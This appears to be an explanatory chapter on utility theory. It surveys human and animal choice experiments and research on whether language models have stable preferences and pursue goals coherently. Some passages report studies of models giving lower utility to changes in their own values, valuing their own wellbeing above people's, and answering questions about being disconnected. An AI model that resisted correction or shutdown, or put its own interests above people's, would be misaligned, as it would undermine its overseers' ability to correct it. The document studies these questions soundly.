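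Economists have proposed many formulas for the utility of money. Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the choices, instead of testing these formulas one at a time. They then tested it on about 1,000 pairs of gambles not used in training. They did the same for less restrictive theories. One of these was prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, and in which people can overweight or underweight probabilities. The least restrictive model was a network that could use any information about both gambles.

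| Model | What it can adjust | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The utility of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Utilities and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of two utility functions and two weightings to apply, given both gambles | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent network | Anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Expected utility theory rules this out because it values each gamble separately before comparing them.

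The mixture of theories model has one utility function that treats gains and losses symmetrically and another that gives losses more weight than equal gains. The model suggests that which one fits best depends on the context, mainly the largest and smallest payoffs on offer and how much the payoffs vary. The same people can therefore look averse to losses in one problem and seem to weigh gains and losses equally in another. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model instead gives the worse gamble a fixed chance of being chosen, whatever the amounts.

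So expected utility is a decent approximation that makes a systematic error. It mispredicted 18.6% of the majority choices and the unrestricted network mispredicted 15.2%, so taking context into account removed less than a fifth of the mistakes. Some of the remaining mistakes may be unavoidable. Srivastava and Sifar (2022) stress in *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* that risky choices are irreducibly noisy, and find it surprising that recent models fit them so closely.

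Majority choices can also mislead, because a group may choose inconsistently even when each member is consistent, as with the company board and its three plans. Peterson and colleagues checked for this with new participants and 1,000 problems and found similar results when they evaluated the models on individuals.

### Adding an inferior option

If each option has its own fixed value, adding a worse option shouldn't change how an agent chooses between the others. But this often changes people's choices, and marketers call the added option a decoy. Biologists have looked for the same effect in animals, which are unlikely to be influenced by advertising or by worries about how their choices look to others.

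Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether the effect comes from the way brains work by studying a slime mould, a single giant cell that crawls towards food and has no brain. The science journalist Ed Yong describes the design in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. One food source contained 3% oatmeal and was in the dark. The other contained 5% oatmeal but was brightly lit, and light damages the mould. The moulds went to each about equally often. The experimenters then added a third source, also in the dark, with 1% oatmeal. It was worse than the first source, and the moulds mostly ignored it, but now about 80% went to the 3% source and about 20% to the 5% source.

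Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* gives a slightly different account, in which the moulds were starved and preferred one of the two foods before the third was added. In both accounts, the decoy increased the first food's share and reduced the second's.

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a relatively unattractive third option changed choices in both species. In the jays, it increased the share of all choices that went to the option it most resembled. This is harder to explain than a change in the ratio between the two original options, because a new option could draw more choices away from one than from the other, but it shouldn't increase the share of either. Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, offered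 jays raisins at different depths inside tubes and found that their preferences formed cycles.

Nematode worms, which have only about 300 neurons, can have cyclic preferences too. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, researchers let worms choose between two odours at a time. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The company board's votes form a cycle because they combine the preferences of members who disagree, but according to the researchers, the worms' cycle did not come from pooling worms with different preferences.

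These effects are common but not universal. Bateson (2002) offered starlings feeders that differed in how variable their payouts were, and found no cycles in the birds' preferences and no option that they chose more often when another was added. The birds did favour their first choice over their second more strongly when all three feeders were available. Armand (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, tested whether flowers without nectar act as decoys and found no evidence that they do. Some ants also avoid the decoy effect when they choose a nest as a colony. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* attributes the difference between these ants and slime moulds to how strongly each amplifies an early lead for one option.

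### When inconsistent choices are good policy

An animal whose choices seem irrational in a laboratory may have a sensible reason for them, or may be following a rule that works well in the wild. In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed mathematically that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can have cyclic preferences and can respond to options that seem irrelevant. This is because the options available now indicate what the animal will probably find next.

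A hypothetical shorebird has ten minutes to feed before the tide returns. A crab gives 5 units of energy and takes all ten minutes to open. A shrimp gives 4 units and takes four minutes. Rivals will eat whichever one the bird leaves, so it should take the crab. If there is also a patch of worms that no rival wants, which gives 3 units in six minutes, the bird should take the shrimp and then the worms, for a total of 7 units. An experimenter who recorded only the first choice would see the bird's preference switch from crab to shrimp when worms, the worst food, were added, but the bird maximises total energy both times. Such examples show that a decoy effect doesn't refute utility maximisation, though it does refute the idea that each food has a fixed value.

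In the laboratory, other choices do leave the animal with less food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between options with different chances of food after a delay. The birds came to prefer an option with a lower chance of food if they learned straight after choosing it whether food was coming, although they could do nothing with the information. They didn't develop this preference if the information arrived just before the food.

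In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase. Suppose that finding prey takes one minute and a full chase takes ten. The predator catches one kind of prey 20% of the time and can tell immediately whether a chase will succeed. It catches another kind 50% of the time but can't tell until the chase ends. Catching the first kind takes five attempts on average but only one full chase, for a total of 5 × 1 + 10 = 15 minutes. Catching the second takes two attempts on average, both with full chases, for a total of 2 × 11 = 22 minutes, so the first kind is better. If the predator had to finish every chase, as the starlings had to wait out every delay, the first kind would take 5 × 11 = 55 minutes per catch and would be much worse than the second.

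Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform well in the environment where an animal evolved, and that some of these may perform very badly in a new one. Natural selection acts on how well a rule does overall, so there is little selection against an inconsistency that seldom arises.

Experiments can also make choices look inconsistent when they aren't. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* argues that this experience can change the animal's state. A bird that has trained with an extra feeder may be hungrier or better fed than before, so it may want something different.

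Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, found that a way of weighing evidence that produces cyclic preferences can make choices more accurate when noise in the brain disturbs the decision. This is evidence against the prediction that pressure for better results will remove all cyclic preferences.

### Utility in the brain

These experiments did not test whether brains represent anything like utility. The best-known evidence that they do comes from dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is larger than expected. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, began by measuring the utility of fruit juice for two monkeys, with a method similar to the one in the bicycle example. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml of juice for certain and an even chance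 of 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has utility 0 and 1.2 ml has utility 1, then 0.76 ml has utility 0.5. Further gambles with 0.76 ml as one of the prizes gave the amounts with utility 0.25 and 0.75, and so on.

The resulting curve was steepest in the middle, so an extra drop of juice was worth most to the monkeys when the amount was moderate. The curves also predicted the monkeys' valuations of 12 new gambles more accurately than the average amount of juice did. In this narrow setting, the monkeys therefore behaved much like expected utility maximisers.

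The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles. In each gamble, the larger prize exceeded the average by 0.15 ml. If the neurons tracked millilitres of juice, they should have responded equally to all three larger prizes. In one comparison, the response was about twice as strong for the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest, as for the small or large one (effect sizes of 1.4, 0.7 and 0.6). The neurons also responded more to a cue for an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml than to one for an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, but the monkeys preferred the riskier one.

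This finding supports the mechanism reading more directly than any choice data could, because theorists defined the utility curve from choices alone and had no reason to expect neurons to follow its slope. According to earlier work that Stauffer and colleagues cite, dopamine responses also put different types of reward on one scale. At least for rewards, that fits poorly with Heylighen's claim that no part of an animal combines the outputs of its many selectors.

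The evidence has clear limits. The main gambles all used probabilities of one half, where people distort probabilities least, so they couldn't have revealed an Allais pattern. Across the recorded neurons as a whole, responses to smaller-than-expected rewards didn't significantly track utility. The signal may also train the brain's values without being the utility the brain uses to choose. A simple learning program given the recorded responses learned to value the gambles in the same order as the monkeys did. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* develops this idea into a theory of how dopamine leads animals to maximise the subjective value of their rewards.

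A monkey trained this way could choose by thinking about the juice, or it could have learned only that one cue is good and another is better. Each monkey had seen more than 10,000 trials with every gamble, which is plenty to learn which cues are better.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

Psychologists can separate these possibilities with an experiment called outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it with rats in the early 1980s. The experiment has three stages:

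1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter puts the rat off that food, for example by making it ill after it eats some. In another version, the rat eats its fill just before the test.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

The last stage has to be run without food. If pressing still produced the food, the rat could learn by experience that pressing now leads to something nasty, and would stop whether or not it had been pressing to get food. Without the food, it can only respond correctly by combining its knowledge that the lever produces this food with its knowledge that it no longer wants it. Rats also give up pressing when nothing arrives, so experimenters compare the rat with others that still like the food.

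After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers. Psychologists call this pressing goal-directed because it depends on how much the rat currently wants the outcome. After long training, rats often keep pressing at nearly the same rate, even though they refuse the food when offered it. Their pressing has become a habit, which the lever and its surroundings trigger whether or not the rat wants the food. This shift doesn't always occur, and researchers have had trouble producing it in people by training alone.

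Suppose a lever press produces food half the time, the food is worth 1 to the rat, and the effort of pressing subtracts 0.1. A goal-directed rat works out that a press is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4. When illness lowers the value of the food to −1, it recalculates the value of a press as 0.5 × (−1) − 0.1 = −0.6 and stops. A habitual rat has stored the 0.4 from its training. The illness lowers the food's value to the rat but doesn't change the stored number, so the rat keeps pressing until enough unrewarded presses lower that number.

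During training, these two rats could press at the same rate and choose the same levers. The same utility function would describe both, and more data of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. Devaluation distinguishes them because it changes the value of the outcome without giving the rat any new experience of the action. It is the closest equivalent in a living animal to halving an entry in a robot's utility table and watching which choices change.

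A habit need not be a mistake. If foods rarely lose their value, relying on a stored number gives the right answer with much less computation, as theories of resource-rational choice would predict. Alternatively, the rat may keep pressing because it has come to enjoy pressing for its own sake. The devaluation test shows only that the rat isn't pressing to get the food. An experimenter could test whether the rat likes pressing the lever by checking whether it will work to reach one.

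A rat that passes the test is also not necessarily an expected utility maximiser, because its preferences could be inconsistent. A goal-directed rat could prefer pellets to sugar water, sugar water to grain and grain to pellets, and still stop pressing for whichever of them had made it ill. Consistent preferences don't guarantee a pass either, since a habitual rat could rank all three foods consistently whenever they were in front of it.

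## Experiments on the preferences of language models

Researchers can test language models much as they test people and animals, by offering options and recording choices. Models are easier to test in some ways. Researchers can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so the model has no memory of the others, and if they have the model's weights, they can inspect its internal activity as it answers. In these studies, a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks the first more often.

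### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes and had 23 language models choose between them two at a time. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, some AIs becoming citizens of Japan, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They labelled one outcome A and the other B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, they asked about only some of them, favouring pairs that looked close in utility and outcomes they had seldom asked about.

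A model may give different answers to the same question, so a single fixed number for each outcome can't describe its choices. The researchers instead gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The language model is treated as if it drew one value from each outcome's curve and picked the outcome with the higher value. The probability that it picks x over y is then

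P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.64, and a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. The difference in means is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should pick the horse Φ(0.6) ≈ 73% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded answers, and the researchers then check how well these predict answers to other pairs.

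Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't let it do so directly. They counted such cases as 50–50, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

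But these answers could also come from one of Thornley's preferential gaps, which a few extra dollars might not close. The jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too big to show whether the answers reflect a gap or indifference.

### A ranking that becomes more orderly in larger models

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, made more consistent choices. In the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1%. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or placed the questions after long extracts of computer code.

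They then tested whether the utilities behaved like expected utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses choices between gambles to define the utility scale. Here the scale came from how reliably a model picked one outcome over another, which didn't guarantee that a gamble's utility would match its expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 1.0 and $0 has a utility of −0.6, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.2, the average of the two. The average gap between the fitted and expected utilities of such gambles was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

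This is better evidence for expected utility than the lack of cycles, which a simple ranking could explain. But it is a less demanding test than Allais's, because a model could often get close to expected utility just by valuing each gamble somewhere between its prizes.

A further test used 20 small scenarios in which a starting state leads to a good or bad ending with stated probabilities. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting state with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 0.7. The larger models' utilities fit this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. The models therefore seem to value some states for what they usually lead to, though they may rely on familiar associations more than on the stated numbers.

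The fitted utilities also imply trade-offs, as Robert's hospital spending did. The researchers estimated these by fitting the curve a × ln N + b to the utility of N units of something, such as lives saved in a given country. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it values one country's people above another's.

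These ratios can exaggerate a mild preference. If a is 0.3 for both countries, a difference of only 0.7 in b produces a tenfold exchange rate, because 0.3 × ln 10 ≈ 0.7. A model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the networks using linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations. They trained each probe to estimate an outcome's utility while the network read a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. The researchers compared this result to the dopamine responses that Stauffer and colleagues recorded in monkeys.

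The probes show that a network contains information about utility, but not that the network uses it to choose. A network trained on human text could represent how much people like kayaks or fear asteroids while some other process determines its answers. Researchers could test this by altering the representation of utility and checking whether the network's choices shift to match.

The models also answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are, say, ten paintings, but they still named something else in nearly 40% of their answers. These answers, too, are only what the models said they would do.

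### Future money and future values

Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later. They estimated from the answers how quickly money lost value with delay. A reward t months away is worth δ^t times its immediate value under exponential discounting, where δ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 + kt) times that value under hyperbolic discounting, where k is a positive constant. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely and the exponential one fitted it poorly, and the gap between the two fits was larger in more capable models. People's choices often follow a hyperbolic curve too.

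Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. Suppose k is 0.1 per month and the agent can have $1,000 in 12 months or $1,150 in 14 months. It values the first at 1,000/2.2 ≈ $455 and the second at 1,150/2.4 ≈ $479, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, the $1,000 is available immediately and the agent values the $1,150 at 1,150/1.2 ≈ $958. It now takes the $1,000, although it has learned nothing new. Someone could charge it a small fee now to switch to the later payment and another in a year to switch back. An exponential discounter avoids this because both values grow by the same factor as the dates approach.

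An agent that maximises consistently over time must keep the same ranking of possible futures as time passes. A hyperbolic discounter that restarts its discount curve every month has a new ranking each time. The experiment suggests that the models would reverse their plans, but it measured delays only from the present and so did not test this directly.

To study models' attitudes to value change, the researchers added outcomes in which one of the model's own preferences is later reversed. For example, a model that now prefers a fall in poverty to a kayak might later prefer the kayak. They measured the severity of each reversal by the difference between the model's current utilities for the two options. Larger models tended to assign lower utility to more severe reversals.

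Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts this pattern, but it has a simpler explanation. A future AI that prefers an asteroid strike to a kayak sounds worse than one that prefers a horse to a kayak, so a model that rated how bad each description sounded would give similar answers. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

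### One ranking with noise, or several rankings

Fitting a bell curve to each outcome treats inconsistent answers as random variation around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models with freely available weights. The models compared items within four sets of 50: US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people by which of them a runaway car should sacrifice.

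The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each option has a fixed score and the same kind of independent noise affects every option, the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A's score exceeds C's by at least as much as B's does. If it picks A over C only 60% of the time, it violates the condition by 20 percentage points, even though A, B and C don't form a cycle.

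The violations were larger than such noise would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed. Some were outright reversals. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

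The condition doesn't quite apply to the model in *Utility Engineering*, because its noise can differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 0.6 and 0.8. Under the formula, A is then chosen over B 60% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 69%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the means give a single ranking. But unequal noise can't explain a cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

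Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws on one of several consistent rankings each time it answers. Its answers can then form cycles for the same reason that the company board's votes did. A statistical model that allowed up to five rankings usually predicted answers on new pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking, and its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

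The number of rankings needed to account for the answers varied widely. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. For the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five and humans needed two or three. The most common human ranking, like Gemma 4's, favoured protecting children and pregnant women.

Models were also inconsistent about facts, so several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. For some combinations of model and task, a single ranking fitted best even though the earlier test had found significant inconsistency, so mixtures of rankings don't explain all of it. Noise that affects related items together could look like several rankings, and nobody has yet identified the separate rankings inside a network.

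These findings are compatible with the cycle rate below 1% in *Utility Engineering*. Most of its 500 outcomes probably differ a lot in value, so few sets of three are hard to rank. Jokes or strangers in a road accident are much closer in value, and noise or a change of ranking can easily reverse a close comparison.

### Position and irrelevant options

In financial choices, models' preferences also have a stable order but an unstable strength. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. For open models, the researchers read the probability of each letter directly from the network.

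They scored the models on several tests, with 1 as a perfect score. Every model ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above its rival. Five of the models show how much the other scores varied:

| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Stable odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
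| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

A score of 0.836 for identical options means that the model picks one letter about 58% of the time and the other 42%. A score near zero means that it almost always picks the same letter. Favouring one letter doesn't affect the outcome when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers corrected for it in most other tests by averaging over both orders.

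The last column gives scores from a version of the decoy experiments on jays and slime moulds. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and in risk, then measured how much the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. Models that treated identical options very unequally also tended to score poorly on this test.

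This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the researchers' noisy utility model requires. It doesn't necessarily violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which concern which option an agent prefers, not how often the agent picks it. If the odds fall from 30:1 to 2:1, the favourite stays the same. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, which matters mainly when two options are nearly equal. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the utility numbers, because those are calculated from how often a model picks each option.

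All twelve models were averse to risk. The researchers measured this by fitting a utility of m − β(s² + m²) to each portfolio, where m is the expected return in per cent, s is its standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. With β at 0.003, a safe portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a utility of about 4.6, while a risky one with 12% and 30% has a utility of about 8.9. With β at 0.011, the utilities are about 3.6 and 0.5. Two models could therefore give opposite investment advice while each followed its own utility function.

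### Lotteries and paid contracts

Models that reason in writing before they answer behave more like textbook maximisers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that written reasoning made them more consistent. They also studied the small model Qwen3-4B in detail. One type of question offered it a sure amount, such as $5, or a gamble, such as a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. The model switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff exceeded the sure amount. It also took stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of giving losses extra weight.

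Here a model may calculate expected values to make its choice, as the mechanism reading requires. But it uses dollar amounts and probabilities from the question, so the calculation is a skill it can apply to any numbers, not evidence that it has a utility function of its own.

Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. A utility maximiser could do this if it believed the unknown chance was below 50%. It would be inconsistent if it still preferred the known chance after the winning and losing outcomes were swapped, because the unknown chances of winning before and after the swap add up to 100% and so can't both be below 50%.

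Prompts about emotion strongly changed the model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When told to act as if it felt anger, it gambled even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount. Adding a pattern associated with fear to the network's activations had a milder effect, and the model's choices still depended on the size of the prize. Any utility function fitted to such choices therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

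In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short computer programs. A model could decline any contract. If it accepted, it had to write the program, and it earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

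All the models overestimated their chances of success. Given those estimates, their decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility, usually with some aversion to risk. If a model treats losing $1 as twice as bad as gaining $1 is good, it should accept a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above two thirds. It should therefore start declining if failures lower its estimate from 70% to 65%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved somewhat like this. After failures, its stated confidence fell only a little, but it accepted far fewer contracts and earned more.

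This test is stricter than fitting utilities to choices alone, because the models reported their beliefs separately. But a model that has just written "90%" may accept a contract simply to stay consistent with its own text. The prompt also gave the models the goal of making money, so the study shows that they can pursue a given payoff fairly consistently, which is different from acting on preferences they already have.

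### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

If a model's fitted utilities measure what it wants, it should work harder for outcomes with high utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. It first fitted utilities to each model's choices about government policies and about numbers of lives saved in different religions, animal species and countries. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' rankings were at least as orderly as earlier work suggests.

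The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two resulting texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

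Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. If preferred outcomes motivated better work, these texts should have won clearly more than half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman checked that the judges could detect better work. When they added an instruction to try hard, the resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced texts that won 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful produced texts that won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

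In the test of direct instructions, the models wrote better when told to try hard, even though both prompts promised to fund a healthcare programme at a children's hospital. They had apparently not been doing their best for the hospital. Part of the improvement may be a change of style, since the instruction also made the texts longer, but an agent that wanted to win could have made that change unprompted. The result counts against one defence of the utility interpretation, which is that an agent that loses nothing by trying hard would do its best for any outcome it likes at all, and so would write equally well to save many lives or a few.

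The models might also have treated the sponsor as fictional. The result for harmful causes is evidence against this, because the models reacted to a sponsor that was no more real. But that reaction may come from training to avoid helping with harm, without any weighing of outcomes.

The experiment tested only how well models wrote, and preferences may influence other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A model's ranking may therefore help predict what it recommends, but not how well it performs tasks.

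### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that a capable model has a fairly stable ranking of answers. Separate groups have fitted rankings to different models and used them to predict most of the choices left out of the fitting. The rankings also hold when the questions are reworded or translated. They are least reliable for options ranked close together, where the answer can depend on the order of the options, which other options are offered, or whether the model switches between rankings.

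A model has one utility function only approximately, and only for a particular kind of question and prompt. Expected utility describes larger models better than smaller ones, and it describes some decisions about money very well. But a prompt about fear can change a model's attitude to risk, and hyperbolic discounting suggests that its ranking of future rewards would change as time passed.

There is little evidence that these preferences motivate action. The probes found utility information that may have no influence on behaviour, and the writing experiment found almost no effect where a motive should have produced one. The evidence would be more convincing if a model gave up something its instructions rewarded to bring about an outcome it ranked highly, and stopped doing so when that outcome was no longer available.

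## How consistently AI agents pursue a goal when they act

A language model can say which outcome it prefers without having to act on that preference, so we may learn little from its answers about what it does in a task that takes many steps. If agents come to resemble maximisers as they improve, their actions should look increasingly like the pursuit of one goal. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory".

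### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested his conjecture by surveying 14 researchers he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group had to consider how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how well the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell either group his conjecture.

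In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by another group. This held for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. The question also combines how simple an entity's goals are with how well its parts work together. A thermostat with one simple aim may therefore seem more coherent than a large company with many aims, even if the company's departments cooperate perfectly. Sohl-Dickstein adds that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. He calls the survey a pilot experiment, and it is better evidence of experts' impressions than of how intelligent or coherent the entities are.

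Even if the conjecture is true, more intelligent agents may still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while an agent with a capability of 100 that uses 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30.

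### Repeated errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. To find out, they gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

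Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the results are right on average.

Suppose two heating robots are each meant to keep a house at 20 degrees, and both miss by 2 degrees every night. One always heats the house to 22 degrees. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error is 2² + 0 = 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. The other heats the house to 18 or 22 degrees with equal probability. Its average is 20, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Its error is therefore also 4, but its error-incoherence is 1.

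Multiple-choice questions work in a similar way. Suppose two agents each get 30% of four-option questions wrong. The consistent agent gets the same three questions in ten wrong every time, picking the same wrong option for each, and always gets the rest right. The random agent has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly and a 10% chance of picking each wrong option. We can write an answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest. A wrong answer then differs from the correct one in two places, which gives a squared distance of 2, so both agents have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

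All of the consistent agent's error is bias. The random agent's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with the correct option first, so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The other 0.48 of its total error of 0.6 is variance, which makes its error-incoherence 0.48/0.6 = 80%. The figure is below 100% because the agent's average answer differs from the correct one.

Hägele and colleagues used three ways of measuring error, including one based on squared distances like this, and found similar patterns with each. They collected at least 30 samples per question in most tests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included:

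- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam.
- SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software. The researchers recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.
- Questions about attitudes that might be dangerous in an advanced AI, such as unwillingness to be disconnected.

They also trained small networks to copy each step of a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, so they knew exactly what goal these agents had.

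### Longer reasoning and larger models

Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where the researchers could measure it. Open-ended questions, such as one about being disconnected, have no single correct answer, so for these the researchers measured only how much the responses varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to the disconnection question almost every time, and this variation also increased with the length of the reasoning.

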